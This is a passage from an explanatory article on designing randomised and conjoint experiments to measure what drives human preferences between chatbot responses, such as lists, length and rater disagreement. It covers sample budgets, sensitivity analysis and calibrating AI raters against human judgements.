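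The graph for the list study should also include the response's other features. A model's writing habits may affect both whether it uses a list and how long its answer is, and length may affect the rater's choice. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For example, omitting an arrow from earlier judgements to the present one means assuming that raters don't get tired.

The table lists common threats, with a remedy for each and what the researcher must still assume.

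| Threat | Visible symptom | Design remedy | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge answers to their own prompts | Different groups ask about different topics | Assign prompts to raters at random | People judge other people's prompts as carefully as their own |
| Features of the responses move together | Accuracy falls on pairs that reverse the correlation | Vary the features independently | Rewriting changes nothing else that matters |
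| Some pairs rarely appear | Fitted choice rates miss the recorded rates | Draw pairs at random from a stated set | The set suits the developer's aim |
| Only some users respond | Approval changes when the request is more prominent | Follow up a random sample | People who ignore the follow-up resemble those who answer |
| Wavering looks like firm disagreement | Choices split evenly | Show some raters the same pair twice | Raters neither remember their first choice nor change their minds |
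| Raters have no preference | Scores vary across similar prompts | Offer an abstain option | Raters abstain only when they have no preference |
| Opposing tastes cancel out | Many different pairs split evenly | Offer three responses | Tastes are unrelated to the responses shown |
| Raters hold false beliefs | A fact-check changes their choices | Show fact-checks to a random half | The fact-check changes only beliefs about accuracy |

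Some remedies, such as randomising which response appears on the left, cost almost nothing, while fact-checks require paid experts. A developer can skip repeats and three-way choices if they need only the average effect of lists, but not if they are considering personalised answers. Jin and Syrgkanis showed that a small randomised experiment and a replay of stored prompts may be enough to compare whole models.

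### Varying several features independently

Conjoint analysis is a standard method in social science for separating the effects of features that usually occur together. People choose between invented profiles whose features the researcher controls. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) showed that randomising the features lets researchers estimate the effects of several at once.

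In one experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, American adults acted as immigration officials and chose between two applicants in each of five pairs. A computer randomly drew each applicant's education, profession, language skills, country of origin and five other attributes. A college degree raised an applicant's chance of admission by 18 percentage points compared with no formal education. Graduates were no more likely than other applicants to speak fluent English, so language skills cannot explain the difference.

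The quantity they estimate is the average marginal component effect. For lists, it is

Σ [P(chosen | list, v) − P(chosen | no list, v)] × p(v),

where v stands for the response's other features and all the features of its rival, and p(v) is how often that combination occurs. If the researcher assigns lists independently of everything else, the estimate is simply the choice rate of responses with lists minus the choice rate of responses without them. It doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for choices.

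Averaging is necessary because there are usually too many combinations to study one by one. In a second experiment, on presidential candidates, eight attributes gave 186,624 possible profiles, but 311 people judged only 1,733 pairs. A chatbot study that used two levels each of lists, length, hedging and formality would have 16 versions of every answer, and every label would contribute to the estimated effects of all four attributes.

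The method assumes that a rater's choice does not depend on the pairs that came before it, or on which response appears first. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking for the influence of earlier pairs by comparing each person's first choice with later ones. Some combinations of features may also be impossible. In the immigration study, the computer never gave a doctor less than two years of college, so the data could not show how people would judge a doctor with no schooling. Similarly, a one-sentence answer cannot contain a five-item list, so the effect of such a list is defined only for longer answers.

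Text is harder to control than a table of attributes. Srivastava and colleagues call it intractable to generate rewrites that change one attribute and nothing unrelated to it. A researcher can randomise the instruction "use a list", but the model may also drop some explanation. The experiment then identifies the effect of the instruction, which may be what the developer needs if the chatbot will receive the same instruction. To attribute the effect to lists themselves, the researcher needs evidence that the other features stayed the same. The researcher can measure those features in the finished texts, or rewrite each text twice, as Reber and colleagues did.

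### Why the mix of other features matters

Suppose adding a list raises a long answer's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points and lowers a short answer's by 10. If half the answers in the study are long, the average effect is +5 points. If only a fifth of the chatbot's real answers are long, the average effect in use is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points. Each average is correct for its own mix of answers, but a developer who relied on the study's average would add lists that make the chatbot's answers less likely to be chosen on average.

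This problem changed the conclusion of a published study. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalysed an experiment on candidates' gender in which all values of each attribute were equally likely. Being a woman appeared to make almost no difference to candidates for Congress (−0.09 points). When the researchers matched the other attributes to those of real members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women at an advantage. They also reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used equal probabilities.

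De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing profiles from the mix of attributes that matters for the question, or reweighting the results to match that mix afterwards. A chatbot developer can estimate the mix from the model's recent answers. Reweighting works only for combinations that the experiment included, and estimates for rare ones will be imprecise. If the new model will write longer answers than the old one, the developer should use the new model's mix.

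An average effect of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. If lists gained 10 points in half the answers and lost 10 in the rest, the average effect would be zero even though lists affected every choice. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) proposes a test of whether a feature matters in any way, given the other features. The test can detect such cases, but a developer would still need to find out where lists help.

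### Giving prompts to people who did not write them

To break the link between raters and prompts, the researcher has to collect prompts from many people and assign them to raters at random, so that experts also judge common questions and other users also judge niche ones. Randomising the responses doesn't do this. In the earlier example, raters would then prefer detail in 60% of comparisons on both kinds of prompt, instead of 78% and 42%.

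A drawback of random assignment is that people judge answers to questions they don't care about and may not understand. Suppose half the participants are experts who choose the detailed answer to a niche question 90% of the time. The other half would choose it 30% of the time if they engaged with the question, but they are bored and guess. Detail would then win 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the comparisons on niche prompts, compared with 60% if everyone engaged, so random assignment would have removed only part of the error.

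A researcher can test whether judging someone else's question affects the choice by having some answers judged both by the person who asked and by strangers with a similar background. If experts choose the more detailed answer 90% of the time on their own niche prompts but 75% of the time on other experts' prompts, judging someone else's question probably does affect the choice. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used a similar design, having people evaluate their own conversations and then asking outsiders to evaluate the same conversations as if they were the users.

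The researcher may also not need to consult everyone. If the chatbot will answer niche medical questions only for people who ask them, the relevant raters are the people who might ask. The researcher could ask people which topics they can imagine asking about, then randomise the prompts on each topic among those who name it. The researcher has to ask this before showing any answers, because an interesting answer could make someone claim an interest in the topic.

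A study can also let users write their own prompts and randomise only the response. In a design from *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026), two models answer the user's prompt, and the user sees and rates one answer picked at random. Users care about the question and read only one answer. The design compares the models fairly for the people who now ask each kind of question, but it doesn't show what other people would think of the same answers.

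### A budget of 20,000 judgements

Suppose the developer can pay for 20,000 judgements and wants to measure both disagreement and the average effect of lists. The table shows one way to divide the judgements. The standard errors are for averages over all prompts and are calculated as if every observation were independent.

| Part of the study | Judgements | Main estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
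| 10,000 single labels on randomised pairs | 10,000 | Effect of a list on the choice rate | 0.01 |
| 2,500 repeat pairs | 5,000 | Average product of a rater's two choices | At most 0.02 |
| 2,500 three-way choices | 2,500 | Share choosing a given response | At most 0.01 |
| 2,500 labels with an abstain option | 2,500 | Abstention rate | At most 0.01 |

For the first row, compare the 5,000 labels in which the left-hand response has a list with the 5,000 in which it doesn't. A choice rate near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is

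√(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = 0.01.

An effect of 5 percentage points would be five times its standard error. Estimating the effect separately for long and short answers leaves 2,500 labels in each arm, which raises the standard error to 1.4 percentage points.

Each choice in the repeat pairs is scored 1 or −1, so the product of the two choices in a pair has a variance of at most 1, and its average over 2,500 pairs has a standard error of at most 1/√2,500 = 0.02. The abstention rate has a standard error of at most √(0.25/2,500) = 0.01. The same formula applies to the shares in the three-way choices, so the study would easily distinguish the 33% and 12% shares in the earlier example of brief, medium and detailed answers.

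Pooling the repeat pairs across prompts can be misleading. Suppose all raters prefer A on the same half of the prompts and B on the rest, and never change their answers. The choices split evenly overall, so subtracting the square of the overall average from the average product gives a persistent disagreement of 1 − 0 = 1. Two firm camps would produce the same value, but here everyone agrees on every prompt.

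*What Does Disagreement Mean?* avoids this by calculating persistent disagreement separately for each pair of responses. But its basic estimate is too low on average by (1 − μ²)/n, where μ is the aggregate preference and n is the number of single labels on the pair. With two labels on an evenly split pair (μ = 0), the shortfall is 0.5.

A better plan is to have two different raters judge each of 5,000 pairs in the first part of the study. The average product of the two raters' choices estimates the average of μ². Subtracting it from the average product in the repeat pairs gives an estimate of the average persistent disagreement. The standard error of this difference is at most √(0.02² + 0.014²), or about 0.025. The estimate assumes that both sets of pairs come from the same source.

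The budget is therefore enough to estimate how common stable disagreement is, but not to identify which prompts cause it. Estimating disagreement for one evenly split pair to within 0.1 takes about 400 repeat pairs, so 2,500 repeat pairs would cover only six such pairs.

The standard errors are also too small if each rater provides many labels, because one person's choices tend to be alike. If each rater provides m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

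√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.05, the first standard error rises from 0.01 to 0.014 if 500 raters each give 20 labels. If 100 raters each give 100 labels, it rises to 0.024, and the 10,000 labels are about as informative as 1,700 independent ones. Five repeat pairs per rater would raise the second standard error from 0.02 to 0.022. Abstaining may be a stronger personal habit, and with a correlation of 0.3 and five labels per rater, the standard error of the abstention rate rises from 0.01 to 0.015.

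The formula applies directly when all of a rater's labels are in the same arm, as they would be if some raters saw fact-checks and others did not. When each rater judges responses both with and without lists, the raters' general habits largely cancel out, and the important difference between raters is how much a list affects their judgments. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for any pattern of correlation within a person. Recruiting more raters is usually a better use of money than collecting more labels from each.

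### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A researcher who already has observational data cannot randomise it, but can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a finding.

Take the chatbot's records, where detail wins 78% of the time on niche prompts and 42% on common ones. An analyst might conclude that niche questions make people want more detail. Now suppose an unrecorded trait raises a person's chance of choosing detail by g, and is more common by h among people who write niche prompts. If the trait has the same effect on both kinds of prompt, it alone produces a difference of

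g × h.

The product of g and h must be 0.36 to explain the whole 36-point difference. Neither can then be smaller than 36 percentage points, and if they are equal, both must be 60 points. In the example, both are 60 points for expertise, because experts choose detail 90% of the time and non-experts 30%, and experts write 80% of niche prompts but 20% of common ones. A trait with a g of 10 points and an h of 20 would explain only 2 of the 36 points.

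The same calculation works for an omitted feature of the responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the prompt, the model and the response's position. If longer responses are also more accurate, by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length, accuracy would have to add 5.56 / 0.5 = 11.1 points per standard deviation to explain the whole association. That is more than five times the size of the association for refusals and disclaimers, which was −2.14 points. A minor feature of style is unlikely to have an effect that large, but accuracy might.

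Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the study's conclusion, but it does not show whether such a confounder exists. People who know the data can then debate whether one that strong is plausible. Comparing the required strength with that of the strongest recorded traits or features is useful, but an unrecorded confounder could be stronger than all of them.

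### Testing on reversed correlations

A developer can also test whether a reward model has learned the wrong feature by using pairs that reverse a correlation in the training data. If longer answers were usually more accurate there, the test should contain pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate. The reversed pairs in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's UltraFeedback experiment are an example.

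The developer should choose test pairs by their features and keep whatever labels the raters give. Kim and colleagues instead kept only the Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, so a reward model that always favoured the shorter answer would score 100% on their test.

Raters also tend to be more evenly split on reversed pairs. If 65% of raters prefer one response in every pair, even a perfect reward model will match only 65% of individual labels. The developer therefore needs to compare accuracy on reversed pairs with accuracy on equally split pairs that follow the usual correlation. With 400 pairs of each kind, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point drop would be clear.

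A good result on this test rules out only the reversal the developer thought of. A reward model that no longer relies on length could still rely on formality, and the developer would need another set of pairs to detect that.

### Can AI raters fill the gaps?

Language models can produce judgements for any combination of rater, prompt and response, including combinations that no person has judged. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when such judgements can replace people's in a randomised experiment.

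Their method does not require AI raters to give the same answers as people. Let x be a person's recorded traits, s the AI rater's judgement, and c(x, s) the average human judgement among cases with that x and s. The researcher learns this calibration function c from experiments that include people, then applies it to AI judgements of the two versions under comparison. The estimated effect on people is

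average of c(x, s) for version 1 − average of c(x, s) for version 0.

This works under two conditions. Surrogacy requires that, given x and s, people's judgement is independent of which version they saw. It fails if flattery sways people but not the AI rater. Comparability requires that the relation between AI and human judgements is the same where the researcher learned it and where they use it.

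Randomness in the AI rater's answers can also shrink the estimated effect. If the random variation is as large as the real variation between cases, a linear calibration based on one answer per case recovers half of the effect, while one based on the average of ten answers per case recovers about 91%.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 of Upworthy's headline experiments, in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. Uncalibrated predictions from GPT-4o mini implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The researchers conclude that flexible calibration closed the gap, because the remaining difference was within sampling error. However, their two calibrated estimates were only 62% and 68% of the real effect.

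Combinations of rater and prompt that are missing from the human data are the hardest case, because there are no human choices to check the AI raters against. Suppose no non-expert has judged a niche prompt. AI raters playing non-experts choose the more detailed answer 50% of the time on every prompt, whereas real non-experts choose it 30% of the time on common prompts. Calibration would then lower the AI figure for niche prompts to 30%. That is correct if non-experts' tastes don't depend on the prompt. But if they would choose the more detailed answer 60% of the time on niche prompts, the estimate would still be 30%.

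Persson and colleagues bound the error that can arise when the calibration data and the AI data overlap poorly. In a check on the Upworthy data, the bound was 3.30. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so the bound ruled nothing out. The actual error was tiny, but the researchers knew that only because they had human results. They also propose a test that can reject surrogacy using past experiments, and warn that passing it does not guarantee surrogacy for a new treatment.

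Evidence from conjoint studies is also discouraging. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published studies with AI raters, giving each rater one participant's demographic details and the same profiles. Five models all came close to people in how often they chose profiles with each attribute, but even random choices could pass this test. If people chose profiles with one value of a two-valued attribute 55% of the time and random raters did so 50% of the time, the distance between them would be 0.035, well within the test's limit of 0.3.

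The models did worse on the harder tests. None reached the required accuracy in predicting individual choices. Errors in the estimated effects often exceeded 5 percentage points, the size of a typical effect in such studies, and estimates for subgroups were even less reliable. Switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would. Hung and colleagues deliberately used cheaper models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's best models may do better, though their training data may include the published results.

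More information about each person may help. In *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), AI versions of customers all gave similar answers unless each could consult its customer's product reviews. But a developer whose data is missing a combination often lacks such records for the people whose views are missing.

AI raters are more useful before the human study. Having them judge all 16 versions of an answer can reveal a failed rewrite or an ambiguous instruction, and the combinations on which different models disagree are good ones for people to judge. Persson and colleagues recommend a larger human pilot when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the change is unlike anything in past experiments.

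### What randomisation cannot supply

Random assignment determines which responses a rater sees but not who becomes a rater. Hainmueller and colleagues ran their candidate experiment on Mechanical Turk workers and their immigration experiment on a population-based sample of American adults. The randomisation was equally sound in both, but only the second sample was designed to represent the public.

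Randomisation does not correct raters' false beliefs. If every rater wrongly thinks that lists are a sign of careful research, a perfect experiment will measure how much that mistake raises the rate at which they choose responses with lists. Randomising what raters are told can expose the belief, but only if the researcher thinks to test for it.

Raters may also apply different criteria. Suppose half of them take "helpful" to mean informative and choose answers with lists 12 percentage points more often, while the other half take it to mean kind and choose them 8 points less often. The average effect will be +2 points, which describes neither group. The researcher can define the word for all raters, or randomly assign each rater one of the two definitions and report both effects. The developer would still have to decide which definition suits the chatbot's purpose, and a larger or better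 randomised study would not settle that.
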